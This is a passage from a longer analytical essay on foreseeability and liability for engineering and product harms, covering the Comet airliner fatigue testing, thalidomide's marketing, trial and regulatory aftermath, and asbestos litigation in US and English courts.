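The safety margin was smaller than it looked. If the test section was the strongest of its kind and the scatter was 9 to 1, the weakest Comet might last only 2,000 flights. If overloading had also doubled the section's life, the weakest might last only 1,000, fewer than the 1,290 the Elba aircraft had made. Harper had no reason to assume the worst on both counts, particularly as he believed the stress was low. But the Air Registration Board's proposal had specifically mentioned scatter and called for loadings above P to allow for it,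 and de Havilland tested at roughly P.

De Havilland could have built a new section and repeated the test. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, calls the reuse of a section from earlier strength tests the "significant misstep". Both complete cabins that the government later tested failed well short of 10,000 cycles, so a new section would probably have failed early too. The 1953 test had taken about two months, so that failure would perhaps have come before the Elba crash in January 1954. In Learned Hand's terms, the burden was one more test section and the possible loss was an airliner full of people. From 1956, British rules required fatigue tests on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests.

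### Flying again after Elba

Cohen also cleared everyone involved in the decision to resume flights. He gave three reasons: only one Comet accident was then unexplained, no country routinely grounded a whole type after a single unexplained accident, and the experts had dealt with every feature they considered dangerous.

The first reason depends on treating the Calcutta crash as explained. But the Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, warned him in March 1954 that the two disasters might have had a common cause. It still recommended flying because "everything humanly possible" had been done.

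That was not quite true. The tank test took less than ten weeks from Hall's decision to the failure of the cabin in late June, and the Comets had been out of service for about ten weeks after Elba. If someone had ordered the test in January, the cabin might have split before the Naples aircraft took off. That is easy to say now, but the extraordinary effort RAE made after the second crash would have been hard to justify after the first, when de Havilland had a test result that seemed to clear the cabin. De Havilland's fatigue test therefore gave false reassurance twice, in 1953 and again after 35 people had died.

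### Epistemic accidents

*Anatomy of a Disaster*, by the sociologist John Downer (2010), defines an "epistemic accident" as one that happens because a technological assumption proves false, even though people had sound reasons to believe it beforehand. His main example is a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its roof over Hawaii in 1988. Boeing had tested half a fuselage through 150,000 pressurizations, but the test fuselage was new, properly bonded and dry, while the aircraft that failed was 19 years old, imperfectly glued and corroded by salt.

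Downer argues that no test can reproduce everything about the real world, so engineers have to decide which differences matter, using the same theories they are trying to test. If a theory is wrong, the design and the test can share the mistake, and the test will appear to confirm that the design is safe. He concludes that some accidents are unavoidable however careful people are. He expects them to be more common in highly innovative technologies and to recur until someone corrects the mistaken belief. The Comet fits both expectations well. It flew higher and at greater cabin pressure than its predecessors, and two aircraft probably failed in the same way within three months.

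Downer argues that warnings of a disaster often stand out only in hindsight, because working technologies are full of small anomalies that turn out to mean nothing. He is responding to an older view, which he traces to the sociologist Barry Turner, that warnings precede disasters and people fail to act on them. Downer's point is fair for the committee that investigated the Elba crash, which had dozens of possible causes to consider and a reassuring test result for the right one.

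It is a weaker defense of the 1953 test, since Harper did not need hindsight to know that the specimen might be misleading. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, accepts that any example of an epistemic accident can be disputed. He concedes that Fukushima fits the label less well if its operators should have reassessed the plant as earthquake science advanced. The same objection applies to the Comet. De Havilland did reassess the cabin when opinion about fatigue changed, but it tested a section that its own chief structural engineer had reason to distrust.

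Downer's category of epistemic accidents therefore fits the original design better than the decision to keep flying after September 1953. It also cannot settle who was at fault, because an accident counts as epistemic only if the false belief was reasonable, and a court would still have to decide whether it was.

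## Thalidomide, 1957–1970: a prosecution that ended without a verdict

Thalidomide damaged the nerves of adults who took it for months, and it caused severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy. Its manufacturer had a much better excuse for the birth defects than for the nerve damage. Doctors were reporting the nerve damage to the manufacturer by 1959, but two doctors traced the birth defects to the drug only in 1961. At least 10,000 children worldwide were born with malformations, about half of them in West Germany, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. Many had phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing.

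The drug company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in West Germany on October 1, 1957, as a sleeping pill and sedative called Contergan. Customers did not need a prescription. West Germany had no general law on medicines until 1961, so manufacturers decided for themselves how to test a new drug (German parliament's research service, *Gerichtsverfahren im Contergan-Fall*, 2017).

### A sleeping pill that did not kill mice

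Grünenthal promoted thalidomide mainly as practically non-toxic. Its evidence was a 1956 paper by three of its researchers, including Heinrich Mückter, the head of research. According to Ruthenberg (2016), in *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy*, they hung a cage of eight mice from a spring. Whenever the mice moved, a wire dipped into acid and an electric current released hydrogen, so less hydrogen meant calmer mice. They counted the mice as asleep once their activity had fallen by half. They could not find a lethal dose even above 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, whereas 300 milligrams of the barbiturate phenobarbital killed half the mice. People often used barbiturates to kill themselves, so this looked like a great advance.

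But the mice could have survived either because the drug was harmless or because it hardly dissolves in water and so very little of it reached their blood. Botting (2002), in *The History of Thalidomide*, notes that Grünenthal never measured how much the animals absorbed. George Somers, the chief pharmacologist of Distillers, which sold the drug in Britain, raised the possibility of poor absorption in print in 1960. He later gave mice a finely ground version in sugar solution, similar to a syrup that Grünenthal had just started selling for children, and found it highly toxic. The earlier mouse tests, like the test on de Havilland's overloaded section, had given a reassuring result for a reason that had little to do with safety.

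The tests on people were no better. A report published alongside the mouse study described 300 patients but had no comparison group and did not state how long the patients had taken the drug. Ruthenberg notes that the clinical studies were far too short to reveal long-term effects.

Grünenthal nevertheless sent circulars to about 50,000 doctors and pharmacists recommending Contergan for sleeplessness, nervousness, menopausal problems and much else. Its partners and licensees sold the drug in dozens of countries. By the winter of 1960 Contergan was bringing in more than a million marks a month, almost half of Grünenthal's turnover.

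### Warnings about nerve damage

A few complaints reached Grünenthal in 1958. From April 1959, pharmacists and doctors told its representatives about patients with dizziness, tingling, and unusually cold hands and feet. In October 1959 a neurologist, Voss, wrote to the company about three patients who had taken Contergan for a year and developed polyneuritis, an inflammation of many nerves. Grünenthal replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice". This was untrue, unless the representatives had not passed on the earlier complaints.

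Voss presented his cases at a medical congress on April 30, 1960. Two weeks earlier, Mückter had acknowledged in an internal memo that reports of side effects were increasing and that some doctors wanted the drug sold only on prescription. "Everything must be done to avoid prescription enforcement," he wrote, because so much of the company's income came from over-the-counter sales. When another neurologist, Frenkel, wrote a paper on 20 patients with nerve damage, company representatives tried to persuade him to withdraw or delay it. He refused, but the paper did not appear until May 1961.

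From September 1960, British packages of thalidomide carried a warning about nerve damage, which in some patients never healed. In West Germany, Grünenthal did not add information about side effects until 1961. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage, and the company applied to have the drug made prescription-only but did not withdraw it.

### How two doctors found the birth defects

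The first known victim was born on December 25, 1956, nine months before Contergan went on sale. Her father worked for Grünenthal and had taken some of the new tablets home to his pregnant wife. The girl had no ears, but nobody suspected the drug.

Doctors began to notice unusual limb defects in 1959. In September 1960 two of them described two severely malformed children, born on consecutive days in the same small town, at a pediatric conference. By August 1961 the Hamburg pediatrician Widukind Lenz had estimated that serious defects of the long bones had become ten times as common in his city.

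The cause was hard to find because many mothers did not think to mention a sleeping pill. Another pediatrician, Weicker, came across Contergan in 5 of the 20 cases he had studied by August 1961. He dismissed it because he believed Americans were also using the drug widely, and they had no such outbreak. In fact, it had never gone on sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the FDA, recalled in an account the agency published that a letter from the German firm gave the same false impression.

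In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride delivered three babies with similar malformations between May 4 and June 8, 1961. The only drug their mothers had in common was Distaval, the local brand of thalidomide, and on June 13 he persuaded his hospital to stop using it. He also told Distillers' Australian representatives, who promised to pass on his concerns. Botting writes that Distillers received their report on November 21, more than five months later.

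Lenz made the connection independently in November. He telephoned Mückter on November 15 and sent Grünenthal a registered letter the next day. A national newspaper published his suspicions on November 26. The company withdrew Contergan on November 27, 12 days after Lenz's call and more than two years after Voss's letter.

Those two years also mattered for unborn children. Thalidomide does most of its damage to embryos between about 20 and 36 days after fertilization, roughly eight months before birth. Ruthenberg reports that more than 900 new victims were registered in 1962. If they were born that year, most of their mothers took the drug after about May 1961, when Grünenthal already had ample evidence of nerve damage. Withdrawing the drug then for that reason would have prevented most of these birth defects, even if nobody had suspected that the drug caused them.

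### Could Grünenthal have foreseen the birth defects?

Ruthenberg condemns the company for playing down the nerve damage, but he considers the birth defects "a real accident and no fault". He argues that no law or regulator required tests for such defects and that nobody would have known which animals to use.

According to *A Barrier to Understanding Teratogenicity*, most scientists before the 1950s believed that outside influences could not reach a child in the womb, apparently because they assumed the placenta blocked them. But this belief was already weakening before Contergan went on sale. In 1941 an Australian eye doctor, Norman Gregg, linked rubella in pregnancy to blindness in babies. In 1952 a doctor reported malformed fetuses after women took the cancer drug aminopterin to end their pregnancies. Kelsey recalled that by 1960 specialists also knew that certain hormones given to prevent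 miscarriage could masculinize baby girls. She described concern about drugs and unborn children as "really a new thing", which suggests that a specialist would have known of the risk but an ordinary doctor might not have.

At least one company had already looked for such effects. In 1954 the pharmacologist Frank Berger published his tests of meprobamate, another sedative. He fed it to rats for 15 months, mated them in the twelfth week and examined their young. Botting concludes that the thalidomide suppliers were wrong to claim that drug companies did not normally test on pregnant animals. Tests of one drug cannot establish what was normal, but they show that such testing was within the state of the art and that a competitor had thought it worth doing.

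The same test probably would not have caught thalidomide in any obvious way, because rats are fairly resistant to it. Kim and Scialli (2011) report in *Thalidomide* that Josef Warkany, a leading expert on birth defects, still doubted in April 1962 that the drug was to blame, partly because experiments on rats had not produced similar malformations. Rabbits are more sensitive. Somers began giving the drug to pregnant rabbits after the withdrawal, and within five months he had published a description of newborns with shortened front legs.

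Researchers have since tested thalidomide in many other animals, and they disagree about what the results mean. *Are animal models predictive for humans?*, a paper critical of animal testing, cites a review of about 10 strains of rats, 15 strains of mice, 11 breeds of rabbits and many other animals, in which the drug caused malformations "only occasionally". Botting, who defends animal testing, argues that many of the negative results came from bad experiments. Thalidomide breaks down quickly in alkaline solutions, so some researchers were probably giving their animals an inactive drug. Rodents also tend to eat deformed young before anyone sees them.

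Botting's most useful evidence comes from about 20 papers, published in the two years after the withdrawal, that reported smaller litters in rats given thalidomide. Many embryos had died and the mothers' bodies had absorbed them. So a test like Berger's might well have shown that something was wrong, though not that children would be born without arms. A company that saw its rats losing embryos would have had good reason to try another species, or at least to keep the drug away from pregnant women.

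Grünenthal could also have told doctors that nobody knew whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, which would have cost much less than new experiments. Justice Schreiber's objection to warnings about unknowable dangers has little force here, because a pregnant woman can usually do without a sleeping pill. Instead, drug companies gave doctors free samples to pass on to women with morning sickness, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*.

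On this evidence Grünenthal could not have predicted the particular malformations, but it could have known that a drug might harm an unborn child and that it had no data on whether this one would. Ruthenberg also assigns some responsibility to the mothers, because they chose to take a sleeping pill. That is hard to accept, because the manufacturer had advertised the pill as harmless.

### Why Frances Kelsey refused approval

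Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. In September her supervisors gave her an application from the American company Richardson-Merrell to sell thalidomide, because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy for a beginner. The 1938 drug law, passed after Massengill's elixir, required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, approval was automatic.

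Kelsey objected at first because the evidence was poor. Merrell had sent reports from about 30 doctors, and she thought many were "more testimonials than scientific studies". The FDA's chemist also found problems, and its pharmacologist asked whether the drug had looked safe in animals only because they absorbed so little of it. Each time Merrell submitted more material, the reviewers found further gaps and declared the application incomplete, which kept the drug off the market.

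In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* by Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor, describing four patients with nerve damage. It had appeared on December 31, but she did not see it for about a month, apparently because of a mail strike. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, she wrote to Merrell in May that the company had known about the evidence of nerve damage but had "not forthrightly disclosed" it. Merrell's representative complained that her letter was somewhat libelous. The company had hoped to have the drug on the market by Christmas, when sedatives sold best.

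The nerve damage also made Kelsey ask about pregnancy. If the drug could injure an adult in a few months, she reasoned, it might harm a fetus exposed for up to nine. She had studied quinine's effects on embryos earlier in her career. Merrell had only one study of pregnant women, and it covered late pregnancy, after the limbs have formed. Ruthenberg reports that the company's medical director wrote the published version under the name of a Cincinnati doctor, Ray Nulsen. Merrell was unwilling to do another study but agreed to a label advising against use in pregnancy.

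Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide because Merrell could not show that it was safe. She did not foresee missing arms and legs, and said she was "very surprised" when Merrell called on November 30, 1961, with the news from Germany. The rule she applied counted missing evidence against the manufacturer, so the FDA did not need to predict what might go wrong. Robert Kehoe's rule for leaded gasoline had allowed the manufacturer to keep selling until someone proved harm.

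Luck also helped, since Merrell might have had the drug on sale by the end of 1960 if its application had been more careful. The company had given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors in the name of clinical trials, and had told some of them not to bother much about keeping records. The FDA later linked ten cases of phocomelia to these samples, and at least seven more to tablets obtained abroad.

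Kelsey's reasoning weakens Grünenthal's excuse from 1960 onward. She had less information about nerve damage than the company did, yet within months it led her to ask about the drug's effects in pregnancy. A court that defined the class of harm as "injury to a fetus" could find that a competent manufacturer would have asked the same question. If the court defined it as "missing limbs", the manufacturer would probably win.

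### The Alsdorf trial

German prosecutors investigated for six and a half years. In March 1967 they charged nine Grünenthal directors and employees with deliberately and negligently causing bodily harm, negligent killing, and breaking the drug laws, as NZPA-Reuter's *Thalidomide Trial* reported at the time. The trial opened on May 27, 1968, in a converted canteen in Alsdorf, near Aachen. Two of the nine defendants were absent because of ill health. The indictment ran to 972 pages, and the prosecution planned to call 352 witnesses.

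Time reported that prosecutors would first try to prove that thalidomide had caused the injuries, and only then that the defendants were to blame. Lenz testified that phocomelia had been extremely rare in Germany until thalidomide came into use. He showed a graph in which the number of cases followed the rise in the drug's sales about eight months later. He had considered and rejected X-rays, nuclear fallout and attempted abortions as other explanations.

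The defense argued that statistics could not prove causation and that nobody could link the drug to a child's injuries without knowing how it worked in the body. Lenz replied that this was "a kind of scientific perfectionism that is not applicable to medicine". Doctors could not ethically test the drug on pregnant women, but experiments on monkeys had produced the same defects.

The demand for a mechanism would have made almost any drug injury impossible to prove at the time. In 2004, Hansen and Harris (cited by Kim and Scialli) noted more than 30 hypotheses from 1966 to 2003 about how thalidomide causes birth defects. Researchers did not identify an important protein that the drug binds to until 2010. The defense could also point to mothers who had taken the drug and had healthy babies, and to mothers of affected babies who did not remember taking it. But the drug was dangerous for only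 about two weeks of pregnancy, which explained most of the healthy babies, and some medicines contained thalidomide without naming it. Above all, the outbreak ended about eight months after the drug left the market. Warkany, who had been skeptical, later called this "the real proof".

In April 1970, with the trial still going on, Grünenthal agreed to pay 100 million marks for the malformed children. In return, parents who accepted the money had to give up further claims. On December 18, 1970, the Aachen court ended the trial without convicting or acquitting anyone. It accepted that thalidomide caused both nerve damage and malformations, but held that each defendant's guilt was slight and that the public had no interest in further prosecution. The judges gave weight to the defendants' guarded admission of mistakes and to their promise to make payments from their own money. (DW writes that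 the court stopped because guilt was impossible to establish, which is not the reason the judges gave.)

The court's detailed reasons on fault, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages quote them, concern nerve damage. The judges did not blame the company for its testing before 1957, because even a conscientious test might not have revealed the problem. They were much stricter about the company's conduct once complaints came in. The court held that when people suspect a new drug of doing harm but nobody has proved it, the manufacturer must bear the risk, since consumers who have not heard of the suspicion cannot protect themselves. Even a slight suspicion, in the court's view, normally obliges the manufacturer to act. It found that Grünenthal had warned doctors and consumers too late and inadequately.

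This was close to the opposite of Kehoe's rule, and it answers Ruthenberg's point about the mothers. The judges also criticized the health authorities and the medical profession's drug commission for hesitating too long.

These findings are hard to reconcile with "slight" guilt, particularly for Mückter, a defendant who had written that the company must do everything to avoid prescription status. In the court's favor, German criminal law applies to individuals, not companies, so the judges had to decide what each person knew and could have done. But this made it easy for a company to behave badly without anyone in it being very guilty. Suspicion about how the trial ended has persisted, and Britain's Thalidomide Trust later hired an investigator to search German state records for evidence of improper influence, according to History News Network's *Documents raise fresh questions about thalidomide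 criminal trial*.

### Compensation without a finding of fault

A 1971 German law moved the settlement money into a public foundation and extinguished the children's claims against Grünenthal, its owners and its staff. The government added 100 million marks of public money, matching the company's contribution. The company's share came to about 40,000 marks for each of the roughly 2,500 affected children in West Germany. Germany's constitutional court upheld the law in 1976.

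The British cases also ended in settlements, and no court decided whether the company, Distillers, had been negligent. The families who sued would have had to prove that Distillers should have foreseen the danger, and it was unclear whether English law allowed a child to sue for injuries suffered before birth. In 1968 Distillers settled with 62 children for 40 percent of what they would have received by winning. Hundreds more were still waiting in 1972, when the *Sunday Times* began a campaign on their behalf, and in 1973 the company agreed to pay about £20 million. The difficulty of proving fault helped persuade European governments to consider strict liability for defective products.

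In November 2013 a Madrid court ordered Grünenthal to pay Spanish survivors €20,000 for each percentage point of disability. A higher court overturned the award in 2014 because they had sued too late, and Spain's Supreme Court agreed in 2015. Many of the survivors had spent decades trying to get the Spanish state to recognize that thalidomide had injured them.

Grünenthal's chief executive, Harald Stock, apologized on August 31, 2012, for the company's not reaching out to survivors for nearly 50 years. He did not accept that the company had been at fault, saying that it had followed the scientific knowledge and testing standards of the time and that its tests could not have detected the danger to unborn children. That defense is plausible for the malformations, but it does not address what the company did after Voss's letter.

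Michael Wirtz, a member of the family that owns Grünenthal, made a further apology in 2021. In *Our Responsibility Today*, the company acknowledges a "responsibility to support" people affected by the drug, which is narrower than responsibility for their injuries. Its foundation, set up in 2012, has helped more than 1,000 people with things such as adapted kitchens and cars.

### The drug-testing laws

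In October 1962 the US Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked and to report serious side effects after it went on sale, according to Global Health NOW. The requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The reporting rule and the FDA's new control over trials in people were more relevant. The first covered the kind of complaints that Grünenthal had kept quiet about, and the second would have prevented Merrell from handing out tablets so freely.

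In 1966 the FDA introduced standard tests for effects on fertility, on the developing embryo, and around the time of birth. Companies generally test for malformations in two species, one of them a non-rodent, usually the rabbit. Britain set up a Committee on the Safety of Drugs in 1963, and the British industry's own experts recommended similar tests. Botting has "no doubt" that these tests would have caught thalidomide. They probably would have, since thalidomide's effect on rabbits was one reason for choosing rabbits, but that doesn't mean they will catch the next drug of this kind. Kim and Scialli think it is unclear whether routinely adding a second species has improved testing.

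West Germany was slower to require proof of safety. Its first medicines law, passed in 1961 while Contergan was still on sale, only required companies to register new drugs. Parliament did not require them to prove safety until 1976.

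## Asbestos, 1930–2005: what manufacturers knew or should have known

Most thalidomide cases ended in settlements, so judges rarely had to say exactly what a manufacturer ought to know about its product, but in asbestos cases they had to do so repeatedly. Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that don't burn, and companies have sold it as insulation since at least 1874. Breathing the dust can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Symptoms usually take decades to appear. Doctors traced these diseases to asbestos at different times, and much less dust is needed to cause mesothelioma than asbestosis. Whether a company "knew that asbestos was dangerous" therefore depends on the disease, the dose and the year.

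### From asbestosis to mesothelioma

In 1928 an asbestos worker in Britain went to hospital with badly scarred lungs, and two government factory inspectors, Edward Merewether and Charles Price, began investigating. They examined people who worked in asbestos dust every day. None of the 89 workers with less than five years' exposure had scarring, but 25.5 percent of those with five to nine years did, and 80.9 percent of those with 20 years or more. These figures come from the Court of Appeal's judgment in *White v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2024), in which Lord Justice Stuart-Smith reviewed the medical literature almost year by year.

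Merewether and Price recommended suppressing the dust, and in 1931 the government made regulations for asbestos factories. But the two inspectors thought that a worker had to inhale some minimum amount before the disease developed. Officials and employers then agreed on a "dust datum", a level they would treat as safe until medical experience showed otherwise. They set it at the dust level in a certain kind of spinning room without extraction fans. The regulations exempted some workplaces where people did dusty jobs only occasionally, for no more than eight hours a week.

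American doctors were soon studying insulation workers, who cut asbestos and fitted it around pipes and boilers. The Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973) dates the first reported cases among them to 1934. The first large survey, in 1945, covered insulators in Navy shipyards and found only three cases of asbestosis. Its report called the work "a relatively safe operation". But 95 percent of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes between ten and 25 years to show. Like the Detroit interviews with gasoline workers in 1925, the survey was done too early. The report did warn that steady work in heavy dust would have produced many more cases.

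In 1955 the British epidemiologist Richard Doll linked lung cancer to long, heavy exposure to asbestos. In 1960 the pathologist J. C. Wagner and his colleagues in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a tumor so rare that some pathologists doubted it existed. Of the 33 cases they reported, 28 had some connection with the asbestos fields of the Cape. Several of the patients had never worked in a mine, including housewives, cattle herders and an accountant.

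Two London researchers, Newhouse and Thompson, then studied 83 patients with mesothelioma. Many had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who had. Among the rest, a significant proportion had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. On October 31, 1965, the *Sunday Times* reported that even very brief exposure might kill.

In 1964, Irving Selikoff and his colleagues in New York reported on 632 insulators who had entered the trade before 1943. By the end of 1962, 45 of them had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with about seven expected from national death rates. The team also X-rayed 1,117 insulators and found abnormal lungs in only 10.4 percent of those who had started less than ten years earlier, but in 94.2 percent of those who had started more than 40 years earlier. This delay explains why the shipyard survey had looked so reassuring.

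### What the companies kept to themselves

Some manufacturers knew about the dangers of asbestos and limited what others could publish about them. In 1935 a trade magazine wanted to print an article on asbestosis. Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company. Simpson told him that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and Brown agreed that the disease should get as little publicity as possible.

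In 1936, several companies began paying the Saranac Laboratory in New York State for animal experiments, on condition that they would decide whether to publish the results. By 1943 its director, Leroy Gardner, had found lung tumors in 8 of 11 mice that had breathed long asbestos fibers. He wanted to repeat the experiment because that strain of mice might have been prone to tumors anyway. Gardner died in 1946. When his colleagues published the laboratory's asbestos work in 1951, they left out the cancer findings because the sponsors insisted.

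The letters are good evidence that two leading companies knew about asbestosis and wanted to keep it quiet. They are weaker evidence that the companies knew people other than factory workers were in danger. Merewether and Price had already published their findings on factory workers, and nothing in the exchange shows that Simpson or Brown was thinking of insulators, let alone their families. The mouse experiment is more damaging, even though it was inconclusive. Its sponsors had a warning about cancer 12 years before Doll's paper, and by suppressing it they held back the state of the art that manufacturers later cited in their defense.

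Lawyers for injured workers did not obtain the Simpson letters until the late 1970s. The first major American case came earlier, so it had to rely on published medical research that any manufacturer could have read.

### Borel and the duty to know as an expert

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. At the end of the day he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and the other insulators believed it dissolved in the lungs. He learned in 1969 that he had asbestosis and in 1970 that he had mesothelioma. He died before his case came to trial, and his widow continued it against six manufacturers.

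The companies argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulators until about 1968. Judge John Minor Wisdom, writing for the Fifth Circuit, replied that the law holds a manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert", the standard that the Feldman ruling later used. A court will presume that the company knows what the science has established. The company must also test its product without waiting for outsiders to warn of a danger, and the more dangerous the product, the more research it must do.

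The companies failed on both counts. Their own expert witness accepted that asbestosis was common knowledge in the 1930s. None of them had ever tested how their products affected insulation workers, or checked whether the dust exceeded the limit that a body of American industrial hygienists had recommended in 1947.

The duty to test is the more demanding half of the rule. If manufacturers had only needed to read the journals, they could have cited the 1945 shipyard survey in their defense. To meet the duty to test, they would have had to investigate what happened to men who stayed in the trade for 20 or 30 years. Selikoff did this with X-rays and a union's cooperation, and a manufacturer could have done much the same decades earlier.

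Three of the six companies put cautions on their packages in 1964 and 1966. Johns-Manville's label told users that inhaling asbestos in excessive quantities over long periods "may be harmful" and advised them to avoid breathing the dust. It did not mention that the dust could kill. Judge Wisdom called the advice "black humor", since insulators had no way to avoid the dust. The other three gave no warning. All six argued that the danger was too obvious to need a warning, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it was unforeseeable until 1968.

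The jury set the damages at $79,436. It found four of the companies negligent, none grossly, but also found that Borel had been careless of his own safety. His widow therefore won only under strict liability, where that kind of carelessness was no defense. She could not show which company's dust had made him ill, a difficulty that had protected the makers of leaded gasoline. But each exposure to asbestos adds to the damage, so the court made every company liable for the whole amount unless that company could prove how much of the harm it had caused.

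Wisdom limited the duty to foreseeable or scientifically discoverable dangers. He did not have to decide what a manufacturer owes when nobody could have discovered the danger.

### Beshada and unknowable danger

The New Jersey Supreme Court took up that question nine years later in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). Nearly 60 workers or their survivors had sued asbestos companies over exposures going back to the 1930s. The companies replied that American doctors had not recognized the danger to people outside the textile mills until the 1960s. Justice Morris Pashman assumed for the sake of argument that this was true, but the court unanimously ruled that it made no difference to the companies' liability.

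Pashman reasoned that strict liability, unlike negligence, depends on whether the product was unsafe and not on the maker's conduct, so the maker's excuse for not knowing is irrelevant. He compared a warning to a seat belt. A car without belts may do far more good than harm, but it is not reasonably safe if belts would make it safer at little cost. The comparison is not very convincing, because a carmaker can always fit a belt, but nobody can warn of a danger that nobody has discovered. Pashman answered that he was deciding who should bear the cost, not what the companies should have done.

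Pashman thought the cost of the injuries should fall on the companies partly because they can spread it. A manufacturer can insure itself and add the premium to the product's price, so that the people who profit from the product and those who use it pay for the injuries. The companies objected that nobody can price an unknown hazard and that the cost would raise everyone's insurance premiums. Pashman conceded "some truth" in this but still thought that making the companies pay was better than leaving the loss with the sick.

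That reply is strong on fairness but weaker on economics, at least for a disease that takes 30 years to appear. Someone who bought asbestos insulation in 1940 paid nothing toward injuries that came to court in 1980. Those costs fell on later shareholders, customers and insurers, and they can be spread only while the company can still pay.

Pashman's second argument was that liability encourages research. What is discoverable depends partly on how much an industry spends on research, he pointed out, in answer to the companies' claim that no incentive can help anyone find the undiscoverable. This is his best argument, and the history of asbestos supports it: manufacturers that had run no tests on insulation workers defended themselves by saying that the danger to those workers was unknown. Under his rule, a company gains nothing by not looking. The rule's drawback is the one Justice Edward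 Panelli raised in the California Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), when he recalled his court's earlier concern that companies would stop developing new products if later scientific advances could increase their liability. That concern is more serious for a new medicine than for an insulation material whose dangers had been reported in journals since the 1920s.

Third, Pashman doubted that jurors could follow a debate about what was "knowable" in, say, 1945, and he expected it to be slow and expensive. A court would have to ask what a scientist could have found with the tests of the day, whether or not anyone ran them, and perhaps also what scientists would have known if the industry had spent enough on research in earlier years. But the jury in Borel's case had managed it. Excluding the history would not always save time either, since a plaintiff who wants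 punitive damages usually has to prove what the company knew.

Schachtman Law's *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*, which criticizes the Beshada ruling, describes a New Jersey trial in which the plaintiff gave up the benefit of Beshada to seek punitive damages. The jury heard the historical evidence and found for the manufacturer. One trial is not much evidence about juries, but it suggests that the outcome could depend on the rule.

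### The courts draw back

The same New Jersey court retreated from Beshada about two years later, when Carol Ann Feldman sued the drug company Lederle over her gray teeth. Lederle asked the court to exempt prescription drugs from strict liability. Justice Schreiber refused, but he limited the duty to warn to dangers that a company knew about or should have known about from "reasonably obtainable or available knowledge". He confined Beshada to its own circumstances without overruling it, and he required the manufacturer to prove that the information had been unavailable. This was a sensible compromise because it excused manufacturers that could not have known of a danger, but left them to prove it, since they had the laboratories and the files.

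*Beshada* remained the rule for asbestos in New Jersey, and a 2020 state court decision restated it. Plaintiffs did not win every case under it, however. In *Becker v. Baron Bros* (1994), the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected the idea that every asbestos product sold without a warning was automatically defective.

The California Supreme Court sided with the manufacturers on the general principle. Carl Anderson worked as an electrician at a naval shipyard in Long Beach from 1941 to 1976, often near people installing or tearing out insulation. He wanted to exclude evidence about the state of the art, meaning what could be known about the risk at the time. Justice Panelli ruled that in a failure-to-warn case, a manufacturer may show that the risk was neither known nor knowable when it sold the product. Otherwise, he wrote, the manufacturer would become "the virtual insurer of its product's safe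 use". Most other states that had considered the question agreed, and the court later applied the same rule to prescription drugs.

The Anderson rule differs slightly from negligence. A manufacturer that reasonably decides not to mention a small known risk might escape a negligence claim, but it can still be strictly liable for the missing warning. Justice Allen Broussard stressed in a separate opinion that the ruling concerned only claims about warnings. European legislators had meanwhile adopted their own rule on undiscoverable defects.

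The choice between Beshada and Anderson should make little difference for insulators like Borel, because a manufacturer with an expert's duty to read the research and test its products could have discovered the danger to them in the 1930s or soon afterward. The choice matters much more for people who breathed only a little dust before 1960.

### Maguire: one shipyard, two dates of knowledge

In asbestos cases, English courts work out a date of knowledge, the point from which a reasonable company should have recognized a particular danger. This date can differ for two people harmed by the same dust.

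James Maguire was a boilermaker at Harland & Wolff's ship repair yard in Liverpool until early 1965. He worked beside men knocking old asbestos off pipes, and nobody gave him a mask or damped the dust. According to Insurance Times, he went home in his work clothes because the yard had nowhere to wash or change. His wife Teresa, whom he had married in December 1961, washed the clothes. He stayed healthy, but doctors diagnosed her with mesothelioma in 2000, and she died in May 2004.

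Harland & Wolff admitted negligently exposing the husband to asbestos but denied that it owed his wife anything. The trial judge called the risk to her "obvious" and awarded £82,000. Another High Court judge had reached the opposite conclusion in 1988 on very similar facts. He thought that almost nobody in industry before October 1965 had considered the danger of dust brought home from work.

In *Maguire v Harland & Wolff Plc* (2005), the Court of Appeal overturned, by two to one, an award over the mesothelioma of a worker's wife. A foreseeable risk of any lung injury would have been enough to make the company liable, even if it could not have foreseen mesothelioma. But Lord Justice Judge could find no one, inside or outside the industry, who had suggested before 1965 that workers' families were at risk. Asbestosis was the known danger, and everyone thought it took a great deal of dust to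 cause it. The husband had clearly been exposed to that much, but his wife's exposure seemed to be far lower. Newhouse and Thompson's 1965 paper then linked mesothelioma to household exposure. In a later case published by Judiciary NI, both sides accepted that companies could be liable to workers' families only for exposure after the end of October 1965.

Lord Justice Mance dissented. According to *Secondary exposure to asbestos*, a summary by Thompsons, a law firm that represents claimants, he relied on a 1960 factory inspectorate booklet that identified workers' overalls as another source of dust. He also thought it obvious that a wife would handle her husband's clothes. His argument is stronger because the yard already owed the husband a duty to keep the dust down, and doing so would have protected his wife at no extra cost.

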